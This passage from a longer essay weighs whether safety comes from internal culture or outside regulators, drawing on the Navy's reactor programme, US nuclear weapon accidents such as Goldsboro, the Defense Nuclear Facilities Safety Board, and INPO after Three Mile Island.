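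NASA noticed that Naval Reactors, like the shuttle programme, settled technical disputes largely within its own chain of command. In this respect it was closer to the shuttle programme than to SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. The shuttle programme lost two crews, so keeping safety decisions in-house is evidently not enough to make an organisation safe, and if internal arrangements explain the Navy's record, the details of those arrangements must matter.

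NASA's shuttle programme manager could overrule the directors of engineering and safety, who could only appeal, whereas a project officer at Naval Reactors needed the technical managers' agreement. NASA also set requirements that it knew its engineers would often miss and then signed waivers, while Naval Reactors set requirements that people could meet and rarely allowed exceptions.

Part of the Navy's safety record is also due to the technology. According to NASA, a shuttle failure can become a catastrophe very quickly, while a naval reactor has large safety margins and gives its operators time to respond. It is hard to say how much of the record this explains, because the office's own engineers chose those margins.

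### What outside auditors found

The best outside check of the programme began with allegations about the Knolls laboratory in New York State. People claimed that the programme had exposed workers to too much radiation, built unsafe reactors and mishandled asbestos and waste. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO to investigate, and its auditors did so from January 1990 to February 1991.

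GAO's team had full access to classified documents. They wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone with information to contact them outside working hours. GAO's own nuclear engineer reviewed the reactor designs. Its health and safety manager took 57 air samples to test for asbestos, and the team compared monitoring results with the exposure records of 153 workers.

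GAO found no basis for the claim that conditions were unsafe. On the evidence it saw, nobody in the programme had exceeded the federal limit for radiation exposure since at least 1967. GAO also read over 1,700 of the more than 12,000 incident reports filed since the programme's land-based training reactors first ran. It read every report since the start of 1988 and every one since 1983 that the programme had marked as slightly more significant than the rest. None described an accident that damaged reactor fuel. In a typical incident, a student pulled out the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down.

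Naval Reactors' field offices carried out 919 formal audits in three years, or about six a week. At the Idaho site, there were 199 radiological deficiencies in a single month, almost all of them minor. As with the hospital departments that Amy Edmondson studied, numbers like these probably reflect people's willingness to record problems, even though they would look very bad in a ranking.

GAO's most useful evidence for the culture view is a comparison with the civilian regulator's rules. The NRC required a shift supervisor at a commercial plant to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training. A shift supervisor at one of the Navy's training reactors needed a technical degree and then at least five years of training and examinations. The laboratories also tested workers for internal radiation more thoroughly than most licensed commercial plants did. In Carpenter and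 Ting's model of drug approval, a regulator adds little when the firm's own standard is higher than the regulator's, as Naval Reactors' was on at least these two points.

GAO's review was limited to laboratories and training reactors on land, and did not include ships. GAO read about 14% of the incident reports, which the programme's own staff and contractors had written. It sensibly invited whistleblowers to come forward, but auditors can't easily find an incident that everyone has kept quiet about.

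The auditors did find one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at a Knolls site while airborne fibres exceeded federal limits. A five-member board sent by Naval Reactors blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled asbestos work. Yet the programme was strict about radioactivity. When GAO's team found a contaminated spot smaller than a dime, the laboratory removed it at once, even though it was within federal standards. Good habits with one hazard evidently did not spread automatically to another. Knolls improved its asbestos work by copying, as far as possible, the way it controlled radiation.

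### A complaint from an employee

A later complaint was a small test of the programme's openness to dissent. In May 2015 an employee told managers that the safety documents for some nuclear facilities were inadequate. The employee resigned in July, and the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General received a complaint in August. Its *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) reports that auditors saw no sign of inadequate safety policies or practices. They partly substantiated one of the three allegations, that the programme had not kept its safety documents up to date, and rejected the other two.

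The details are less favourable to the programme. In 2011 it had compared its own rules with the Energy Department's nuclear safety rules, from which it is exempt, and found several major differences. By the time of the audit it had dealt with two of them but had not fully considered others, including whether to have a single process for handling employees' safety questions. Managers had discussed the concerns with the employee at length and drawn up a plan, but put the plan off until 2017 because other work had priority.

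The programme believed that its practices were at least as safe as the department's rules, and the auditors gave no reason to doubt this. Some of the remaining differences were only about where to file documents. Still, nobody outside the programme could set a deadline. The inspector general could only suggest that it finish the work, whereas a regulator that issued permits could have withheld one until it did.

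But organisations subject to the rules don't always follow them. The same inspector general had found in 2010 that Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that did have to follow the department's rules, had not updated or fully implemented the safety analyses for 5 of its 14 nuclear facilities. A follow-up in 2015 still found problems. The two programmes do different work, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the site with more outside rules did worse.

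### Advice from outside

Outside experts reviewed Naval Reactors' designs from the beginning, so people who credit regulators for strong safety records can reasonably ask whether these reviewers did some of what a regulator does.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors* (1966) is a letter describing how this worked. The committee was a panel of experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 1961 presidential directive gave the Defense Department the main responsibility for the safety of military reactors, but required it to obtain the AEC's comment or concurrence on its safety standards. The committee thought that the naval programme complied with the directive. The AEC handled its responsibility for the operation of naval reactors through its Division of Naval Reactors, and left safety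 review to its regulatory staff.

The first half of that arrangement was weaker than it sounds, because Rickover ran both the AEC's Division of Naval Reactors and the Navy's office, so he did some of the AEC's supervision of his own work. The regulatory staff were separate, and they are better evidence of independent oversight.

The committee complained mainly about military reactors outside the Navy. The regulatory staff did not routinely receive operating reports on all the Army and Air Force reactors, and it was unclear whether they had to act on the reports they did receive. The committee wanted the AEC to be clearly responsible for reviewing the safety of every military reactor, except where military considerations had to come first. So in 1966 the naval programme had both an unusually strong internal organisation and clearer outside review than the other services.

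In later years the NRC reviewed new designs and major modifications. GAO called these reviews voluntary because Naval Reactors requested them without being required to. They sometimes led to changes, as when Naval Reactors ordered modifications to a training reactor after the NRC objected that it did not meet certain limits on the radiation it might release in an accident. Another, in Idaho, did not directly satisfy the NRC's rules on where to put a reactor, but the NRC accepted it because hardly anyone lived nearby. GAO wrote that the programme had acted on "certain comments" by the NRC, which leaves unclear what happened to the others.

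Naval Reactors also benefited from the NRC's work on civilian plants. Between January 1988 and August 1990, one of its laboratories reviewed 360 NRC documents about faulty or unreliable commercial equipment and found that 30 applied to its own reactors. An organisation with a poor culture might not have reviewed them, but the laboratory would have had fewer faults to learn from if a regulator had not collected them from the whole industry.

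Congress oversaw the programme less closely. It paid for the ships, heard testimony from Rickover and asked for the GAO review, but it also wrote the programme's exemptions into law, and its committees could not check engineering details such as the design of a valve. Foreign governments may have applied steadier pressure. The office's deputy director told GAO that American nuclear warships visited the ports of more than 50 nations and dependencies, which accepted them on the assurance that they were safe. The Navy knew that one bad accident could close many of those ports to its ships.

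How much these outsiders contributed depends on what would have happened if Naval Reactors had rejected serious advice, and GAO gives no example of this. Rickover might have gone ahead with a reactor that the committee had called dangerous, or he might have found it politically impossible, in which case the committee had something close to a veto. The sources do show that the office asked for criticism it could have avoided, which counts in favour of the culture view even if the criticism came from outside.

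### Is Naval Reactors a regulator?

Private companies run the laboratories, build the ships and supply the parts, and to them Naval Reactors is a powerful outside body. Whether the case shows one organisation policing itself, and so supports the culture view, or instead supports the gatekeeper view depends partly on whether we count these companies as part of the organisation.

| Who does the work | Is Naval Reactors outside that group? | What Naval Reactors can do |
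|---|---|---|
| Contractors at the laboratories | Yes | Approve or reject designs, audit the work and require corrections |
| Shipyards | Yes | Inspect without warning and stop unsafe work |
| A ship's crew | Yes, though both belong to the Navy | Test the crew's knowledge and refuse to let a new reactor start |
| Naval Reactors' own engineers | No | Overrule them through the director |

According to NASA, a new reactor can't start up for the first time until a headquarters team has examined the crew and the director has personally given permission. For a shipyard or a crew, this is much like needing FDA approval. An official on site also had the authority to stop the people doing the work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Navy's record came from trusting them.

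The comparison with the FDA doesn't hold at the top of the organization, however. The FDA neither develops drugs nor needs any particular drug to succeed, whereas Naval Reactors designs the reactor, manages the project and has to deliver a working ship. If its director decides a risk is acceptable, no licensing body has to agree. The President, Congress or the two departments could intervene, but none of them routinely examines the director's technical decisions.

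Naval Reactors seems best treated as an internal gatekeeper. Inspectors with the power to stop work were everywhere, so the case gives little support to the idea that good attitudes are enough. But it is still a serious problem for the usual gatekeeper view, which holds that the power to refuse must belong to someone who doesn't want the product.

### How good is the record?

By mid-2003 the programme had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years and had 103 reactors in service. A fleet that size adds about 100 reactor-years annually, which brings the total to roughly 7,600 by 2025. By the rule of three, zero accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is compatible with a true accident rate of up to about 1 in 2,500 per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would have an accident every 25 years on average.

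Is that better than the civilian industry? American commercial plants have run for very roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the best-known core melt among them was at Three Mile Island. If civilian reactors melt down once in N years of operation, and naval reactors were exactly as risky, the chance of the Navy's clean record would be

P(no accidents) = exp(−7,600 / N).

With N at 5,000, a fleet no safer than the civilian one would have had about a 22% chance of a spotless record.

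The result depends on what counts as a civilian accident. In 1966 a blockage in the cooling system partly melted the core of Fermi 1, a small experimental power reactor near Detroit. Some people would leave this accident out because the reactor was so unlike a normal power plant.

| Civilian core melts counted | Civilian rate | Naval accidents expected at that rate | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
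| Three Mile Island | 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Three Mile Island and Fermi 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% |

Even this makes the comparison look firmer than it is, because a rate based on one or two accidents is very uncertain. Suppose the two fleets were equally safe and had one accident between them. The civilian fleet accounts for 5,000 of the 12,600 reactor-years, so the chance that the accident would be civilian is about 40%. With two accidents, the chance that both would be civilian is about 16%. So we can't conclude from these numbers alone that the Navy's reactors are safer.

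The culture view can be right even if the Navy's reactors are no safer than civilian ones. Civilian plants have had a licensing regulator throughout, so if the Navy has done about as well without one, such a regulator can't be indispensable. The gatekeeper view would hold only if the Navy had done clearly worse, and nothing in the record suggests that it has.

The two fleets differ, which weakens any conclusion drawn from comparing them. Naval reactors are much smaller. GAO noted that the seven training reactors then operating had less power combined than one typical commercial plant and seldom ran at full power. A smaller core produces less heat after shutdown, when most of the danger of melting arises, and a ship is surrounded by cold water. But a submarine has to survive the shock of battle and change speed suddenly, and its crew can't be evacuated.

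The count is also hard to verify, since most of the evidence comes from the programme and much of it is secret. GAO asked officials to reconsider 11 classified documents, and they agreed that six should not have been secret. One classified report described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO thought the programme was overcautious about foreign spies and was not hiding its problems, but that the secrecy had made the public suspicious. The land-based reactors that GAO checked had run for 247 reactor-years, enough on their own to exclude only a rate worse than about 1 in 80 per reactor-year. For the ships, outsiders largely have to take the Navy's word. The Navy would find it hard to conceal a melted core from so many sailors, shipyard workers and foreign ports, but it could more easily conceal a small amount of fuel damage.

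The count also covers only accidents to reactors. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought that flooding probably came first and that the reactor then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. If they were right, the reactor worked as designed, but its shutdown still contributed to the loss.

Finally, most of those 7,600 reactor-years were not very exploratory. By 2003 the office's policy was to avoid changing designs and procedures unless the benefit was clear. The early years were the most exploratory, and a clean record over the first 300 reactor-years (an arbitrary cutoff) rules out only accident rates above about 1 per 100 reactor-years.

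### Other military reactors

If statistics can't separate skill from luck, comparing the Navy's reactors with other military reactors may help. Neither group needed a civilian licence, so licensing can't explain any difference in their safety.

The US Army was developing small reactors for remote bases. On 3 January 1961, three men were working on one of these, the SL-1 in Idaho, which was shut down for maintenance. One of them lifted the central control rod much too far by hand. The power surged within a fraction of a second and caused a steam explosion that killed all three. The design allowed a single rod to start the reactor, and the procedure relied on a person not to pull it too far.

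The Army and Navy reactor programmes both operated under the AEC, with much the same freedom from licensing, so the SL-1 accident is some evidence that internal organisation made the difference. But it was one accident at one reactor, which is thin evidence about a whole service, and outside review may also have differed. According to the Advisory Committee's letter, review of the naval programme was clearer than review of the Army's five years after the accident, though the letter doesn't show how large the gap was in 1961. Naval Reactors took the accident seriously enough to use it in training.

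The Soviet Navy is a better comparison because it was building the same kind of ship at the same time. It had several fatal reactor accidents:

- In 1961 a coolant pipe failed on the submarine K-19, which had no adequate backup cooling system. Sailors built one inside the reactor compartment, and eight died of radiation sickness within weeks.
- In 1968 part of the core overheated on K-27, an experimental submarine whose reactors used liquid metal as coolant. Nine of the crew died.
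- In 1985 workers near Vladivostok were refuelling K-431 when a mistake in lifting the reactor lid set off a chain reaction. The explosion killed ten people.

Luck is not a very convincing explanation for this contrast. If the two fleets had the same number of reactor-years and were equally safe, the chance that all three accidents would be Soviet would be 1 in 8. Published histories list several more Soviet accidents, and including them would make the chance smaller.

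Neither navy had a licensing regulator, so the lack of one can't explain the contrast either. The comparison supports the view that what happens inside an organisation matters a great deal. For example, the American submarine *Seawolf* went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium whose steam system leaked, and Rickover had the reactor replaced with a water-cooled one within a few years. The Soviet Navy, by contrast, kept developing submarines with liquid-metal-cooled reactors after the deaths on K-27.

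But the two countries differed in many other ways. The American programme had more money, a legislature that could order an investigation, and outside experts who could criticise its designs without fear. A Soviet engineer who thought a submarine was unready had fewer people to report it to. So the contrast is strong evidence that a navy can run reactors safely without a licensing regulator, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without any outside scrutiny.

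### Why the culture lasted

Rickover retired at the end of January 1982, and Reagan's order took effect the next day. Its stated purpose was to preserve the programme's structure, policies and practices, and it fixed the director's term at eight years. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The Navy can't remove a director who causes delays unless the Secretary of Energy agrees.

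Congress wrote the order into law in 1984 and moved the provision to another part of the U.S. Code in December 2025. The section that now contains it, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, keeps the order in force "until changed by law", so a president cannot cancel it without Congress.

The internal culture therefore had outside help, because the law protected the people who could say no, even though no regulator approved the reactors. The office also faced no pressure from competitors or shareholders. A company could easily copy the letters, the written dissents and the fixed fees. It could even give its head of safety an eight-year contract, but in most companies the board could pay off that person and appoint someone more compliant.

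## The case for doubting the record: nuclear weapons

The United States has built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons since 1945, and none has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, even a partial one. Bombers carrying them have crashed, caught fire and collided in mid-air. In several of these accidents the ordinary explosive inside a bomb went off, and two of them spread radioactive material over a wide area. In 1990 the physicist Ray Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*.

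Supporters of both the culture view and the gatekeeper view can cite this record, since engineers at the weapons laboratories worked hard on safety and several official bodies oversaw them. Doubters think neither culture nor oversight deserves so much credit, because they believe some of the accidents came close to disaster and that it was avoided partly by luck.

### Two theories of accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case for doubt in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used American nuclear forces to compare two theories. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can avoid serious accidents for a very long time if its leaders put safety first and it has backups for people and equipment that might fail. It must also learn from its mistakes and train people well enough that leaders can trust those closest to a problem to deal with it.

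According to Perrow's normal accident theory, these measures can't prevent every disaster in a system where parts interact in unplanned ways and failures spread faster than anyone can intervene. Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. Commanders care about readiness, budgets and promotion as well as safety, and people who expect blame tend to keep quiet, so an organisation may learn little from a close call.

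The theories disagree sharply about backups. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the runway. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have seen much the same signs they expected from a surprise attack.

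Sagan chose nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. The forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and in over 40 years they had no accidental nuclear explosion and no accidental war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in their records. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

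Todd La Porte, a leading high reliability scholar, replied in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had studied and described what a few unusually successful organisations did, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, but had never promised that good habits would prevent every accident. A defender of the nuclear forces could add that somebody caught the mistake in each of Sagan's cases, as the officer in Wisconsin did, and that reliable organisations are supposed to catch mistakes this way.

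This is a fair reply, so a list of close calls can't separate skill from luck. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder to answer. In October 1962 radar operators in New Jersey briefly reported a missile launch from Cuba, because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 test data got into the live warning system at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. An organisation that learned well from its mistakes would presumably have separated test data from real warnings in those 17 years.

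### What 32 accidents can show

Accidents to weapons are easier to count than close calls. The Defense Department has published a list of 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints it with critical comments. An event belongs on the list if, for example, a weapon burned, its conventional explosive went off, or it was lost.

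None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of an explosion of up to about 9% per accident. In 1968 the Defense Department set a limit of one in a million per accident (letter reproduced in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, 1990). So the record can't exclude a risk almost 90,000 times the limit. The true risk may have been far lower, but no realistic number of accidents could confirm that the weapons met the limit.

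Even the 9% figure is valid only if the accidents were equal trials, and they weren't. With many early bombs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until they needed it. A bomb without its capsule couldn't produce a nuclear explosion, though it could still do damage. One that fell from a B-47 near Florence, South Carolina, in 1958 wrecked Walter Gregg's house and injured his family. In 16 of the 32 accidents, either the capsule was not installed or only parts of weapons were present.

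That leaves 16 accidents that may have tested a complete weapon, including one whose details the department kept secret. These also varied. One warhead fell 75 feet down a missile silo and lost its source of power when it hit the bottom. Others burned on runways, and one sank in the Pacific with its aircraft.

| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | Highest chance of a nuclear explosion compatible with none |
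|---|---|---|
| Any accident on the list | 32 | 9% |
| An accident that may have involved a complete weapon | 16 | 17% |
| A weapon that may have been complete in such an accident | at least 29 | 10% |
| A weapon in any known incident, 1950 to 1968 | at least 1,200 | 0.25% |

The figure of 1,200 comes from a 1970s study mentioned in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*. Most of those incidents were presumably minor, so counting them all favors the safety record, but even that count is consistent with a risk 2,500 times the 1968 limit. Counting each weapon separately also favors the record, because bombs in the same crash tend to have similar outcomes.

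The record does show that the designers had made their weapons hard to set off by accident. If each of the 16 accidents had carried an even chance of a nuclear explosion, the odds against getting none would have been about 65,000 to one. But with a 10% chance each time, there would still have been a 19% chance of getting none, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

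The list is incomplete. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the list had 17 entries in 1968, 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. It also notes that the list omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, although the department had told the press about at least two of them at the time. Adding accidents that ended without a nuclear explosion would make the statistics look slightly better. More seriously, the official summaries may leave out how close an accident came to something worse.

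### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The plane was on airborne alert, the Air Force's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs of roughly four megatons each fell from the aircraft. In its summary, the Defense Department says little about the first bomb except that its parachute opened and the landing hardly damaged it.

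*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a fuller account from a 1987 review by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety engineering. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit. The bomb then behaved much as it would have over a target. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches sensed the fall, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because the crew had left the ready-safe switch on "safe".

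The second bomb's parachute did not open. A February 1961 Sandia analysis, included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), found that the impact had turned this bomb's ready-safe switch to "armed" but had also damaged the electrical contacts. The bomb's high-voltage battery had never started, so the bomb was further from a nuclear explosion than the first. Official accounts disagree even about whether its conventional explosive detonated on landing. The department's summary reports no explosion, while the 1987 review says it did detonate.

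People also disagree about how close the first bomb came to a nuclear explosion. The reassuring view is that the bomb had a switch to prevent one and the switch worked, while the opposite view is that only one switch prevented it. An internal Sandia film acknowledges both views and adds that the same kind of switch had operated by mistake in 30-some other incidents.

Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, was more pessimistic. He corrected several errors in a popular account of the accident, including an exaggerated estimate of the bomb's power, but agreed that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that he called his memo "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials in 1963 that the country had escaped an explosion "by the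 slightest margin of chance".

Nobody can calculate a probability from 30-some faults without knowing how many of these switches there were and how often crews used them. But the people who knew the bomb best were not reassured that the last switch had held, and their opinion deserves more weight than a general belief that such weapons are hard to set off.

Goldsboro also exposed a weakness in earlier estimates. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate first. Suppose that each control has a 1 in 30 chance of failing in a crash (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, all four controls will fail in about one in 810,000 crashes, which is close to the 1968 limit. But if a crash defeats three controls at once, only the fourth can prevent an explosion, and the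 chance of one is 1 in 30. Much the same thing happened to the first bomb, because one violent break-up set off a series of steps that were supposed to need human action.

### Who made the weapons safer?

Of the accidents on the list, 31 happened by the middle of 1968 and only one in the next 12 years. The Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968, partly because of the crash at Thule and an earlier one at Palomares, in Spain, where the explosive in two bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Defense Department also cites the rising cost and the arrival of missiles that made armed bombers less urgent. So the Air Force had fewer accidents partly because it flew fewer armed bombers, and it might not have made that change for safety alone.

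The engineers at Sandia have a stronger claim to credit for making the weapons themselves safer. The military's wish for weapons that crews could use at once had made their task harder. New bombs in the late 1950s came with the nuclear material sealed inside, which removed the protection of a separate capsule. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, studied the dangers systematically, collecting accident reports from armed services that were reluctant to provide them. He concluded that a weapon ready for use could never be absolutely safe.

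The 1968 limits also came from inside the weapons programme. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them out in letters to the commission. In ordinary storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was not to exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. The limit of one in a million applied to abnormal conditions such as a crash or a fire. (The National Security Archive describes this as a yearly limit for the whole arsenal, but Walske's letter states it per warhead exposure or accident.)

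Four years later Sandia found a practical way to meet the stricter demands. Its engineers enclosed the critical electrical parts in a protected region, which the power to arm and fire the weapon could enter only if two "strong links" were both closed. One link closes only when an operator enters specific information, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight to a target. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, so the two together should meet the limit if they fail independently. The engineers also added a "weak link", a part that the bomb cannot explode without and that breaks early in a fire.

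The culture view would predict this sort of work, but the engineers couldn't make anyone install what they had invented. A government task group reported in 1985 that the technical means to make the stockpile safer were known in 1973, yet nobody began modifying existing weapons until 1984. Sandia's own reviewers warned in the mid-1970s that some weapons might be unsafe in a crash or fire. Senior officials put off the repairs in favor of more studies and gradual improvement because no weapon had yet exploded by accident.

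Some of the armed services' reasons for resisting were substantial. In 1983 the government chose a conventional explosive for the Navy's Trident II missile that is more likely than a newer type to detonate in a violent accident. The newer explosive was heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, making each one less powerful, or losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range. Officials judged that the extra safety would be slight, since submarines kept the missiles well away from the public. The directive of the time required only as much safety as operational requirements allowed.

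In 1990 Congress asked three physicists to review the safety of nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, and the other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster. They were independent of the people then running the programme, though Foster had once directed Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design warheads.

The Drell panel praised the government's safety record but found that only 52% of the stockpile had Sandia's modern electrical protection. It also learned that new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than designers had believed. After 45 years of work, designers were still discovering hazards in deployed weapons. In its report to the House Armed Services Committee, the panel also noted that the officers who reviewed weapons for safety usually answered to the service that wanted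 the weapons.

In one earlier case, publicity had achieved more than private warnings. Experts had worried since 1974 that an older missile, the SRAM-A, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion if a bomber caught fire on the runway. The Air Force kept it on alert bombers until June 1990, when the government removed it after the public learned of the danger.

The panel wanted independent "Red Teams" to look for faults in each design, with direct access to the two cabinet secretaries responsible. It also wanted the government to require proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. Kelsey had applied the same standard to thalidomide, but she could withhold approval until the company met it, while Drell's panel could only recommend it.

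Most of the panel's concerns went away during the 1990s. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group critical of the weapons programme, gives the retirement of older weapons as one of the main reasons. The end of the Cold War had made many of these weapons unnecessary, so we can infer little from the improvement about whether the services would have given up useful weapons for safety alone.

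The doubters therefore seem right that the clean record makes the weapons programme look better at managing its risks than it was. Its engineers were inventive and often frank, but for years they lacked the authority to get their fixes installed. A body with the power to withhold weapons from service might have got them installed sooner, though during the Cold War a president could well have overruled it.

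### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the best-known American defence oversight board, came too late to explain the safety record of nuclear weapons, though people sometimes credit such boards with it. According to Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Congress authorised the board in September 1988 because of growing concern about the weapons plants, eight years after the last accident on the Defense Department's list. Congressional investigators had found safety problems throughout the main plants and blamed pressure to produce more weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*.

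The Board oversees the plants and laboratories, but it does not license weapons or approve their designs, and it could not have prevented a bomber from breaking up in the air. Only one of the 32 listed accidents clearly involved the kind of work the Board now oversees. In that accident, in 1963, explosive components blew up while three workers were taking apart obsolete weapons in San Antonio. All three escaped with minor injuries.

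Even at the plants, the Board can only advise the Energy Secretary, who by law both operates and regulates them. Weapons Complex Monitor notes that the department doesn't have to follow the Board's recommendations but must respond to them publicly. The Board has some influence because a public response can be embarrassing.

Even that influence depends on having enough members. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023 (DNFSB, *Press Releases*) and again early in 2025, when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left only two members (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). One of the two left that October, making Patricia Lee the only remaining member, with a term that runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025).

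The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still had only one member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a blog post that urges readers to lobby Congress. That leaves it without a quorum, so it can't issue formal recommendations. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the chair wrote to Congress that summer to say the Board also could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases.

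If a licensing body loses its quorum, companies that need its permission may have to wait, which gives them a reason to press for new members. The weapons plants could keep operating when the Board lost its quorum, and Los Alamos was increasing its production of plutonium cores at the time.

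## The case that outside pressure and internal culture produce each other

The FDA's veto relied on a stubborn reviewer, and a law protected the culture at Naval Reactors. Supporters of the third view expect such mixtures because they think outside pressure and internal culture produce each other.

It is easy to agree that both matter. The third view makes a stronger claim, that weakening either one would also damage the other.

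### How the two could feed each other

If a regulator can close a nuclear plant, the plant's managers have a reason to pay for safety engineers, since a long shutdown would cost far more than the engineers' salaries. The engineers can then gain standing inside the company. An engineer who objects to a cheap repair can say that the regulator won't accept it, and may win an argument she would otherwise have lost to the person in charge of the schedule. Her team also produces test results and incident reports, which the regulator's inspectors use to decide where to look. If the inspectors visibly act on what they find, workers learn that reporting a problem gets it fixed, and that a manager who punishes them for it may face consequences. More workers then report problems, which gives both the engineers and the inspectors more information.

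The same process can run in reverse. If inspectors ignore what workers tell them, fewer workers will risk speaking up, and the inspectors will find fewer problems. The plant's safety record will then look better, which makes it easier to cut the safety engineers.

Safety may depend heavily on whether workers feel protected when they report hazards. In March 2010 the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had its safety culture assessed. The reviewers thought the rig was relatively strong in many respects, but 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig exploded a few weeks later, killing 11 men. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the disaster, describes the survey and concludes that the industry needed both a stronger regulator and a different culture.

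### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

American nuclear power is the best-documented case for the third view. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. Officials quoted in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) said that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

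The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident wanted strict standards from the regulator, and also told the industry to set and police its own. The National Academies noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered tighter regulation of how utilities were organised and managed, which it had largely left to the utilities themselves. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the utilities set up their peer body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Because they acted under the threat of new rules, INPO was partly a product of outside pressure.

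INPO inspects each plant about every two years. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other companies' plants for that visit. They watch crews deal with simulated emergencies and examine how the plant handles maintenance, training and its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists so that plants don't aim at ticking boxes. The inspectors on loan take what they have seen at other companies' plants back to their own utilities.

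The plant then gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade in a private meeting. When the commission wrote, there were 26 chief executives, and about 40% of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

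An executive who has to explain a 4 to 25 others at the private meeting probably feels some shame, though the commission wrote that the meeting is not intended to shame anyone. Jim von Suskil, a utility vice president who had watched INPO for years, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about what they have done and how they will improve.

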